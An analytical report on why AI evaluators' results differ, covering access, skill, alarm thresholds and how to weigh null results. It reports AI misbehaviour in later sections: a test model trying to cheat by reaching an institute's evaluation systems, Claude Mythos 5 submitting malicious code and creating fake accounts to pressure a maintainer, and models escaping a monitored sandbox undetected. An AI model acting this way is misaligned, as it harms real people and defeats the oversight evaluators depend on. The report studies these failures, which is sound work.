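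The results don't prove that the Chinese companies trained on the public tests. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had nearly the same scores as V4 on both SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench. If contamination had inflated only V4's public score, V4 should have done worse than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, but it did slightly better. PortBench may instead be better at separating models whose scores are close together on an older test. To isolate the effect of contamination, an evaluator would need public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

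### How far to trust CAISI's estimate

Outsiders can't check a private test, so DeepSeek can't find out whether some PortBench tasks were faulty or whether the scoring rejected valid programs. CAISI also has evidence from a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which V4 trailed Opus by a similar margin. But CAISI estimated V4's score on that test from a subset of the tasks, so this evidence is weaker than a full run would provide.

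CAISI is also part of a government with an interest in the result. In a February 2026 statement about its work with other countries' institutes, CAISI (2026) promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. Its best defence against a charge of cherry-picking is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop a test after seeing V4 do well on it.

The commitment doesn't rule out bias in the original choice of tests, and CAISI changes its tests from one report to the next. It used four domains to evaluate the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, added abstract reasoning for V4, then left it out for GLM-5.2. The difference between a lag of eight months in one report and six in another may partly reflect these changes, though there is no sign that CAISI made them to lower a Chinese model's score.

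Some of CAISI's findings also favoured DeepSeek. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models would have had little reason to publish the cost comparison.

Other estimates are closer to eight months than to two. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That average covers many models, so it doesn't measure V4's own lag. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes DeepSeek's own estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

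Overall, the evidence supports a lag of roughly half a year or somewhat more, but the lag varies widely between domains. A company choosing a model for mathematics could reasonably treat V4 as equal to Opus 4.6, while a government worried about hacking should give more weight to the tests on which V4 was far behind.

### The same test with a different set-up

Two evaluators can also disagree when they run the same test on the same weights. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

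This apparently doesn't lower every model's score by the same amount, so it affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek's table lists Opus 4.6 at 80.8%, and CAISI measured 79%. Opus lost about two points and V4 lost almost seven, which turned a tie into a five-point lead for Opus. Part of the change could be due to chance, since V4's score on this test has a margin of error of nearly three points.

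The two set-ups allowed very different amounts of work. DeepSeek let the model take up to 500 steps, with up to 512,000 tokens in view at once. CAISI capped each attempt at 500,000 weighted tokens, where a token the model writes counts in full, a token it reads for the first time counts 25%, and a token it rereads counts 2%.

Rereading adds up because an agent rereads its record at every step. If the record averages 100,000 tokens over 500 steps, the model reads 50 million tokens. Weighted at 2%, those alone count as a million tokens, twice CAISI's whole budget. Most repairs probably don't need an attempt this long, but DeepSeek's limits would allow one, unlike CAISI's.

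CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 involved several other choices that the weights alone don't settle:

- **Numerical precision.** CAISI ran a compressed version of the model, which stores its numbers less precisely, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It reproduced two of Z.ai's results to check that the compression did little harm.
- **Prompt.** On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published. It merely asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, but the scores were 5–10% lower without it.
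- **Safeguards on the other models.** For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters and other outer safeguards that the public versions have.

Because of the last choice, access can affect even an estimate for an open-weight model. The lag compares the Chinese model with American models, which are closed. An evaluator with only the public versions of the American models might count refusals of hacking tasks as failures, which would make the Chinese model's lag look shorter. DeepSeek had a different access problem. It left GPT-5.4 out of its tests on very long texts because OpenAI's API failed to answer a large share of its queries.

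### Joint tests by government institutes

DeepSeek and CAISI each had a stake in the result. A cleaner comparison comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include Britain, Singapore, the United States and the European Union. Its members ran joint tests to learn how their methods differed, so none of them gained from a high or low score.

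*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed), describes the first exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test. Some SQuAD2.0 questions can't be answered from the text, to test whether the model would make up an answer.

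| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, reasoning before the answer |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their first results were 6.5 points apart. The institutes then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the model's final answer and how many tokens they allowed for reasoning. After the correction, the model's error rate in Singapore's test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the test setup had caused about six in ten of the errors first counted.

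The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0 to see how much the prompt mattered. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and scored more than nine points above the British team. Neither result was wrong, because the British score measured the model's performance with simple instructions, while the American score was closer to the model's best.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. Results from a prompt that suits a model badly reveal little about what that model could do. By this standard, the first GSM8K results contained a fault, while the SQuAD2.0 results needed only a description of the prompts.

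*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) summarises the network's second exercise, which looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise was the largest and tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the cybersecurity half of this exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on capture-the-flag tasks. They agreed on a common baseline, and each then changed different settings. The results are therefore more useful for understanding the effect of settings than differences between institutes.

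The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. The better of the two models solved about two-thirds of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark but only about a tenth of those in the other, Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, hurt one model's performance but not the other's. These results fit the DeepSeek case, in which the choice of tests also mattered most. However, the two models were weak on Cybench and may have been too limited to benefit from a better set-up.

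Broken test environments were a less visible problem. A search of the Intercode transcripts for error messages found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues think that stronger models could have worked around most such faults. Still, a team that finds and repairs them will tend to report higher scores than a team that doesn't.

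The other half of the exercise tested agents for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Humans and two AI judges assessed the same transcripts. In 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, they disagreed on whether the agent had passed. For example, when an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification, humans failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

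Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out in an overall pass rate. But the AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, so a team that relied on AI judges would tend to report that a model was safer than a team that relied on humans would, even if both teams had the same weights, tasks and model outputs.

The network's guidance doesn't yet cover agents, which require teams to make the most choices about tools, scaffolds and environments. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans to give agents particular attention next.

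### When nobody else has the weights

An older dispute over a closed model was harder to resolve. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI administers. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports that o3 did worse in Epoch's own results, published the following April, than OpenAI had stated.

Both the test and the model had changed in between. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's comparison of an older set of 180 problems with a newer set of 290. It also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release. The foundation said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

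The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only when the company announced its record. It also reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch told mathematicians that OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions before the announcement. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch kept a separate set private for independent tests.

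Outsiders couldn't separate these causes, because OpenAI had not published the weights of the version it tested in December. With V4, CAISI could reproduce one of the developer's results and then look elsewhere for the source of the gap.

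## How can a gap between two evaluators be divided into access and skill?

When only the developer has the weights, an outside team usually differs from the company's team in both access and skill, so a gap between their results could come from either. A small model shows what it would take to divide the gap. Let Y(g, a) be the share of a model's real problems that group g finds under access a. Suppose a company's team and an outside team look for the same 20 problems, and that we know how each would do with deep access and with only an API. The figures are invented:

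| | Deep access | API only |
|---|---|---|
| Company team | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Outside team | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In practice, the company's team has deep access and the outside team has the API. The company's team finds 16 problems and the outside team finds six, so the observed gap is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

To divide the gap, start at the outside team's 0.30 and change one thing at a time until the result is 0.80. The answer depends on what changes first:

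| Order | Access effect | Skill effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access, then skill | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Skill, then access | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average of both orders | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The orders give different results because deep access adds 0.40 to what the outside team finds and only 0.30 to what the company's team finds. This difference, called the interaction, is 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.70 + 0.30 = −0.10. It is negative because access and skill partly replace each other. The company's team can work out from a model's outputs some things that the outside team sees only with deep access. The interaction would be positive if only experts could make much use of deep access. For example, it would be +0.20 if the outside team had found only 0.40 with deep access.

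The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends a version of it for economics, where simpler splits often depend on the order in which factors are considered and may not add up to the total.

The Shapley value is a fair way to share credit, but it's a poor guide to decisions because the 0.35 it assigns to access doesn't match the expected effect of changing either team's access. Giving the outside team deep access should produce a gain of 0.40, and taking deep access away from the company's team should produce a loss of 0.30.

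The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of factors. Two factors with two settings each need four cells, and three need eight. In the earlier invented example, there were at least eight possible reasons for the 20-point gap between Team A and Team B. Treating each reason as a factor with two settings gives at least 256 cells, and the teams' two reports fill two of them.

### The same calculation for wages

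Economists use a similar method, the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, to study wage gaps, such as the one between men and women. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) describes how researchers fit a separate equation for each group to predict wages from characteristics such as education and experience. They then divide the gap into the part that arises because the groups have different characteristics and the part that arises because the same characteristics earn the groups different wages.

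For evaluators, access plays the part of education, and skill is what a team gets out of the access it has. If x is 1 for deep access and 0 for an API, the invented figures give these equations:

- Company team: Y = 0.50 + 0.30x
- Outside team: Y = 0.30 + 0.40x

One version of the method divides the gap into three parts. The difference in access, measured by how much access helps the outside team, contributes 0.40. The difference between the equations at the outside team's level of access contributes 0.20. The interaction between these two differences contributes −0.10, which brings the total gap to 0.50.

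Another version divides the gap into only two parts, so the researcher has to choose whose figure to use for the effect of access. The company's figure gives 0.30 for access and 0.20 for skill, while the outside team's gives 0.40 and 0.10. Averaging the two gives 0.35 and 0.15, the same as the Shapley value. Jann traces the averaging approach to a 1983 paper by Reimers.

Jann warns that the part of a wage gap that measured characteristics don't explain, which people often attribute to discrimination, also includes the effects of everything the researcher didn't measure. A skill effect calculated by subtraction likewise includes the effects of any differences in time, token budget, scoring and luck that the comparison doesn't account for separately.

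Wage researchers also have the advantage that education varies among both men and women, so they can estimate how much it affects wages within each group. If the company's team always has deep access and the outside team never does, nobody can estimate how much access affects either team's results.

### Two of the four cells are empty

A reader of the two real reports would know only the 0.80 and the 0.30. Plausible assumptions help surprisingly little. Suppose that extra access never hurts and that the company's team is at least as skilled as the outside team. Both missing numbers must then lie between 0.30 and 0.80, which still allows two opposite explanations:

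- The company's team would find 0.80 even through an API, and the outside team would find 0.30 even with deep access. Skill then explains the whole gap.
- The company's team would find only 0.30 through an API, and the outside team would find 0.80 with deep access. Access then explains the whole gap.

One more test would narrow this down. If the company's team repeated its work through the API and found 0.50, that would show that deep access adds 0.30 to that team's result. The skill gap would be 0.20 when both teams use an API, and the averaged access effect would lie between 0.15 and 0.40.

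To get a single number from three cells, the reader would have to assume that access and skill don't interact. Under that assumption, the outside team would find 0.60 with deep access, but in the example it would find 0.70.

No published experiment has tested the same two teams on the same problems under both access conditions. AuditBench held skill fixed by using a single AI investigator, and the government institutes' joint tests held access fixed by using open weights. Adding the access effect from one to the skill effect from the other would be wrong, because the models and tasks differed and the sum would again assume that access and skill don't interact. Dividing the gap would require an experiment designed to test both teams under both conditions.

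Another difficulty is that nobody knows how many problems a real model has. The reports would list 16 and six problems, but a reader couldn't tell whether the company had found 16 out of 20 or 16 out of 200. Researchers can avoid this by planting a known number of problems in a model, though these may be easier to find than natural ones.

### What counts as skill?

The split also depends on where one draws the line between access and skill. One way to draw it is to imagine the two teams swapping desks and to count as skill only what each team would take with it. Permissions, documents, deadlines and computing budgets would stay at the desks, so they count as conditions.

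By this test, a token budget is a condition. A well-built scaffold is mostly skill, because another team with the same access might have built a worse one. But a scaffold takes time to build, and it may contain knowledge the company shared, as when OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own coding scaffold. If only one of two teams had received that guide, part of the difference between their scaffolds would be an access effect.

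The number of staff is best treated as a separate factor from access and skill. It changes with the team, but ten testers aren't more skilled than two just because there are more of them. If staff numbers are counted as skill, a "skill" gap may only mean that one organisation could afford more people.

Access and skill are even harder to separate because evaluators learn to use deep access by having it. A company's testers can work with activations and fine-tuning every day. An outside team that has only used APIs would probably make poor use of them at first. Suppose it would find 0.40 of the problems in its first month with deep access and 0.70 after a year. An experiment run in the first month would attribute 0.10 of the gap to access and the remaining 0.40 to skill. But much of that 0.40 would exist only because the team had never had deep access before.

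Short trials can therefore understate the value of lasting access. For example, the team in the 2025 sandbagging exercise might have trusted its probe readings more if it had already used the same probes on many models.

### The threshold for raising an alarm

Y counts only the real problems a team finds, so a team that called everything a problem would score 1.00. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they report a problem.

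Suppose every suspicious behaviour gives the evaluator evidence of some strength. For harmless behaviours the strength varies around 0, and for real problems around a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator raises an alarm when the evidence is stronger than a threshold c. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

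hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

Two teams with d′ = 1.5 tell real problems from harmless behaviour equally well, but can report very different results:

| Threshold | Real problems flagged | Harmless behaviours flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (lenient) | 77% | 23% |
| 1.5 (strict) | 50% | 7% |

The 27-point gap in hits comes from the teams' different thresholds, not from access or ability. A reader needs both the hit rates and the false-alarm rates to discover this, because d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate), which is 1.5 for both teams. Even the gap between 0.80 and 0.30 in the main example could come entirely from thresholds. With d′ = 1.5, a team that flags 26% of harmless behaviours will find 80% of the real problems, and a team that flags 2% will find 30%.

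Both thresholds can be sensible. The 0.75 threshold is best if half of suspicious behaviours are real problems and a false alarm is as bad as a miss. The strict one is best if half are real problems but a false alarm is about three times as bad as a miss, or if the two errors are equally bad but only about a quarter of suspicious behaviours are real problems.

Incentives affect evaluators largely through this threshold. If an alarm would delay a profitable launch, a company's team has a reason to set a strict threshold. An outside evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill has a similar reason, and METR's practice of leaving out some unflattering claims works like a strict threshold for publication. The company's team may be more lenient in private, where a mistaken warning to a colleague does little harm. An organisation that gets attention and donations for discovering dangers also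 has a reason to be lenient.

Incentives can change a team's threshold for reporting a problem. They can also change how hard the team looks, and so how good its evidence is. Equal access would not remove either effect. An embedded team that wants the company to invite it back may see far more than it did from outside and still report less of it. The threshold is therefore a third factor in the gap, alongside access and skill, unless the teams are compared at the same false-alarm rate.

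### Can extra access make an evaluator worse?

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is better than another for every possible purpose. He used "experiment" for any observation that depends on an unknown fact. One experiment is more informative than another if a person can use the first to achieve any level of risk they could achieve with the second, no matter how serious each kind of mistake is.

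Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as useful as a second for every decision whenever someone could reproduce the second's results from the first's by adding randomness, without knowing the truth. Sherman and Stein showed the converse for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

Suppose a test flags 90% of real problems and 10% of harmless behaviours. A second test is identical, except that coin tosses replace a quarter of its results, chosen at random. The second test flags 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of real problems and, by the same calculation, 20% of harmless behaviours. Anyone who has the first test can imitate the second, so an ideal user never has a reason to prefer the second.

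An evaluator with a model's weights can run the model and read only its outputs, as an evaluator with an API does. In theory, then, having the weights can't make an evaluator worse off, as long as the deeper access includes everything in the shallower one. But the weights don't include the filters that a company runs around its model, so an evaluator who has only the weights can't test the product's safeguards the way a customer can.

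In many pairs of experiments, neither is better for every purpose. A third test might flag only 50% of real problems but just 1% of harmless behaviours. Adding randomness can't turn it into the first test, which flags 90% of real problems and 10% of harmless behaviours, or turn the first test into it. Someone more worried about false alarms should choose the third test, and someone more worried about misses should choose the first. Similarly, an evaluator with the training data but no weights may be better off for some kinds of problem, and one with the weights but no training data for others.

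Blackwell's result assumes a user who knows exactly what each signal means and can process it without effort. An example adapted from *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Forecasters must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. They are graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if both are heads, 0 if not), so lower is better.

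| What the forecaster learns | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always 25% | 0.1875 |
| The result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| The result of an unrelated toss, mistaken for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

The forecaster in the last row would have done better with no information. An ideal forecaster would have known that the toss was unrelated and ignored it. The AuditBench agent made the same kind of mistake when it followed up false confessions that its steering tool had produced.

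Using deeper access also takes time away from other tests, and testers who rely on the company's information may adopt its view of which problems are worth looking for.

The form of the extra information may matter as much as the amount. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists who read a language model's step-by-step reasoning tended to be more accurate than those who got a list of possible diagnoses from it or no help. The pattern was similar for radiologists with more and less experience, and for easier and harder cases. Likewise, a company may help evaluators less by giving them a large folder of transcripts than by explaining how it produced the transcripts.

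### What made some forecasters better

Satopää and colleagues divided accuracy into parts using data from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probability and some to teams that could debate their forecasts. Each year they put the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams.

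In the model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z* is above zero, and each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z. The model defines three properties of that reading:

- bias = E[Z] − E[Z*], a tendency to forecast too high or too low
- information = Cov(Z, Z*), how closely the reading follows the truth, from 0 to 1
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*), variation that has nothing to do with the truth

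The researchers compared pairs of groups on the same 87 to 191 questions, using forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. Since the contribution of each part depends on the order, they averaged all six orders, as the Shapley value requires. This is how much each part lowered the comparison group's Brier score:

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
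| Trained instead of untrained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams instead of trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise accounted for the largest part of the gap in every comparison, even for training designed to reduce bias. Satopää and colleagues estimate that eliminating noise would cut the error of a typical comparison group by about 50%, and that removing bias or supplying perfect information would each cut it by about 25%. The superforecaster comparison is weaker evidence about causes than the other two, because the organisers selected superforecasters for their past accuracy.

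If AI evaluators are similar, part of the apparent difference in skill is inconsistency, and the same team might judge the same transcripts differently a month later. Clear scoring rules and a second reader could then help as much as deeper access. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in a follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simply averaging people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging the judgements of five evaluators with API access should therefore make the result steadier, but it would not reveal what none of them could see.

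The model does not separate access from skill, because "information" means the signals that forecasters actually use. Superforecasters scored 0.60 for information and untrained individuals scored 0.32, though both groups could read the same news. An AI evaluator could score low for information because the company withheld a document or because nobody on the team understood it.

It also has its own identification problem. Forecasters who knew about their bias and noise and corrected for them would produce the same pattern of forecasts as people with no bias or noise but less information. Satopää and colleagues therefore assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. This assumption would be doubtful for professional evaluators, who often know that their tests are unreliable and so word their conclusions cautiously.

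About ten days before the tournament's questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams, and Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to win. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance can report 0.5% instead. This slightly improves their score in the 95% of cases where the event doesn't happen, but lowers their score on average because the penalty is large when it does. An evaluator whose reputation depends on how often it is right could similarly benefit from reporting that rare dangers are absent.

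The biggest obstacle to repeating this work on AI evaluators is the amount of data it requires. In the researchers' simulations, the estimates became much more precise as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200. Human teams rarely audit more than a handful of models whose true state is known, and the sandbagging exercise had five. AI investigators can run hundreds of audits, but the results would describe those investigators' skill and might not apply to human teams.

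### What made some radiologists miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated skill from thresholds among radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays in American veterans' hospitals. X-rays were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so the radiologists at a hospital saw similar patients. Because they also worked from the same kind of image, differences in access could explain little of the variation between them.

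Radiologists still differed widely. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The researchers counted a case as missed if the radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia and the patient turned out to have it soon afterwards. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of radiologists by miss rate raised the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

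Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer, so some were worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The signal detection model can produce this pattern. A radiologist with d′ = 2.5 and a threshold of 1.25 catches 89% of cases and wrongly diagnoses 11% of healthy patients. One with d′ = 1 and a threshold of 0.3 catches only 76% of cases and wrongly diagnoses 38% of healthy patients.

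Chan and colleagues estimated that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so less skilled radiologists sensibly set a lower threshold for diagnosing a case. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in their diagnoses. In the researchers' model, improving skill did more good than making everyone follow the same guideline, because radiologists with different skill levels need different thresholds.

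The number of warnings an AI evaluator issues is therefore a poor measure of its skill. A team may warn often because it finds more problems or because it can't tell which of its suspicions are justified. Requiring every evaluator to use the same threshold for warning would hide this difference without removing it.

The study's method would be hard to copy. Companies choose their outside evaluators and often give them different jobs, so the assignment isn't close to random. Problems that an evaluator missed may appear after release, but the company usually learns of them first and may not publish them. Warnings are also hard to check. If a company retrains its model in response to a warning and the model then behaves well, outsiders can't tell whether the retraining fixed a real problem or the warning was false.

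## How should a reader weigh reports made under different access?

Most readers can't order a new test under equal conditions, so they have to work with existing reports. A report's conditions matter more for a null result, meaning that the evaluator looked for a problem and did not find it, than for a finding. If someone with only a chat window gets a model to write working malware, and a second team reproduces it, the model can write malware, even though neither team had the weights. The value of a null result depends on the evaluator's sensitivity, which is the chance of finding a problem that is there.

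### What a null result is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain hidden problem, and an evaluator who never raises false alarms finds nothing. If p is the reader's starting probability and s is the evaluator's sensitivity, the new probability is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If 200 of 1,000 such models have the problem, an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.3 catches 60 of them and misses 140. The 800 sound models also get a null result, so 140 of the 940 models with a null result have the problem, or about 15%. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.8 misses only 40, which leaves 40 out of 840, or about 5%. The first evaluator's null result lowers the reader's estimate only slightly from the initial 20%, though the two reports might use the same words.

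Real evaluators sometimes raise false alarms, so findings need to be reproduced. If the evaluators above also flagged 10% of sound models, an unconfirmed alarm would have a 43% chance of indicating a real problem if it came from the weaker evaluator, and a 67% chance if it came from the stronger one. Once another team has reproduced the behaviour, the first evaluator's sensitivity no longer matters for judging whether the finding is real.

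Few reports state their sensitivity, the share of real cases their methods detect, but evaluators can estimate it by trying their methods on known cases. The AI Security Institute ran a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to see how many the monitor missed. The institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds on the amount of cheating.

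Anthropic learned by chance that one of its searches had missed an incident. In July 2026, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

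The second null result is much stronger because it covers far more transcripts. The scan also found the four known incidents again, but this is only a modest check on its sensitivity. A scan that catches half of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four, and the staff already knew what these four looked like. The scan also used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by its first stage, so it could have missed any kind of incident that Claude consistently fails to recognize.

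The number of runs also limits what an evaluator can detect. In a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. At a rate of nine in 43, an evaluator who made five runs would have a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. If the worst behaviour occurs once in 43 runs, ten runs would miss it 79% of the time.

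A model's belief that it is in a test weakens the evidence from good behaviour more than the evidence from bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

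### Combining reports on capability, propensity and safeguards

For capability, the highest sound result is the best lower bound on what the model can do. Averaging it with lower scores mixes the model's ability with other evaluators' small budgets and weak scaffolds. But "sound" excludes several kinds of high score:

- If the model trained on the test's questions, the score may reflect memory.
- If the scoring gives credit for cheating, the score may be far too high, as in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.
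- If the evaluator told the model which answers were wrong, the score is a lower bound only for users who can get the same feedback.

Low scores can also be faulty. The AI Security Institute once set up a cyber test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve, so a zero would not have measured the model's hacking ability. The model tried to cheat, and went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems.

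The highest score should also be treated with caution because it may partly reflect luck. Suppose ten equally good teams each run 50 tasks on a model that succeeds half the time. Each score has a random error of about seven percentage points, and the highest of the ten will be about 61% on average. A reader who takes the highest score will therefore overestimate the model, and the error grows with the number of teams. Rerunning the winning set-up removes most of this bias, because the second score is not chosen for being high.

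How often a model behaves a certain way in tests depends on the scenarios, so evaluators who report different rates may all be right. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to test how often others refused to help with research. The testing model's instructions told it to try to find misalignment. Removing that line from the tests on ordinary research slightly raised the refusal rate of a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An average over such scenarios means little unless they occur in the same proportions in real use. But a bad result in one realistic scenario still counts even if the model behaves well in all the others.

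Two rates may also differ because they have different denominators. UK AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is more useful for judging the monitor, and the 16% figure for judging what happens when someone asks this model to escape.

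For safeguards, one confirmed successful attack outweighs many failed ones, because other attackers can copy it. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 both report no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that would allow the most serious misuse. To weigh these null results, a reader needs to know how many hours skilled attackers spent trying. One such jailbreak would overturn either result, provided it worked on the safeguards that customers face. If Anthropic then fixed the flaw, the jailbreak finding would apply only to the older version.

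### When agreement counts for less

Several null results are stronger evidence than one if the evaluators miss different things. If five evaluators each have a sensitivity of 0.3 and no false alarms, and their misses are independent, the chance that all five overlook a real problem is 0.7^5, or 17%. Five null results would then lower the reader's probability of a problem from 20% to 4%.

Now suppose that all five have black-box access, and that half of all real problems do not show in a model's outputs. Each evaluator finds 60% of the visible problems and none of the hidden ones, so each still has a sensitivity of 0.3. But together they miss about half of all problems, and their null results lower the probability only to 11%. A hundred such evaluators would also leave it at 11%, while adding one evaluator with deeper access who finds half of the hidden problems would lower it to 6%.

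Shared tools have a similar effect, because a fault in a tool affects everyone who uses it. If all the evaluators test the same early snapshot, they will all miss a problem that later training introduces. When outside evaluators rely on information from the company, their result can also partly repeat the company's own.

METR (2026) based its observations of Mythos 5.2 on API access to an early snapshot and on information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with Anthropic's researchers, and the model's strong performance on one task. Of these, only the task result is evidence that METR produced itself. Anthropic also had the chance to edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

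That summary comes from Anthropic's system card for the model. The guide to the card in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists sections on both METR's and UK AISI's results. A reader who sees METR's conclusion on its website and again in the card has therefore seen the same evidence twice.

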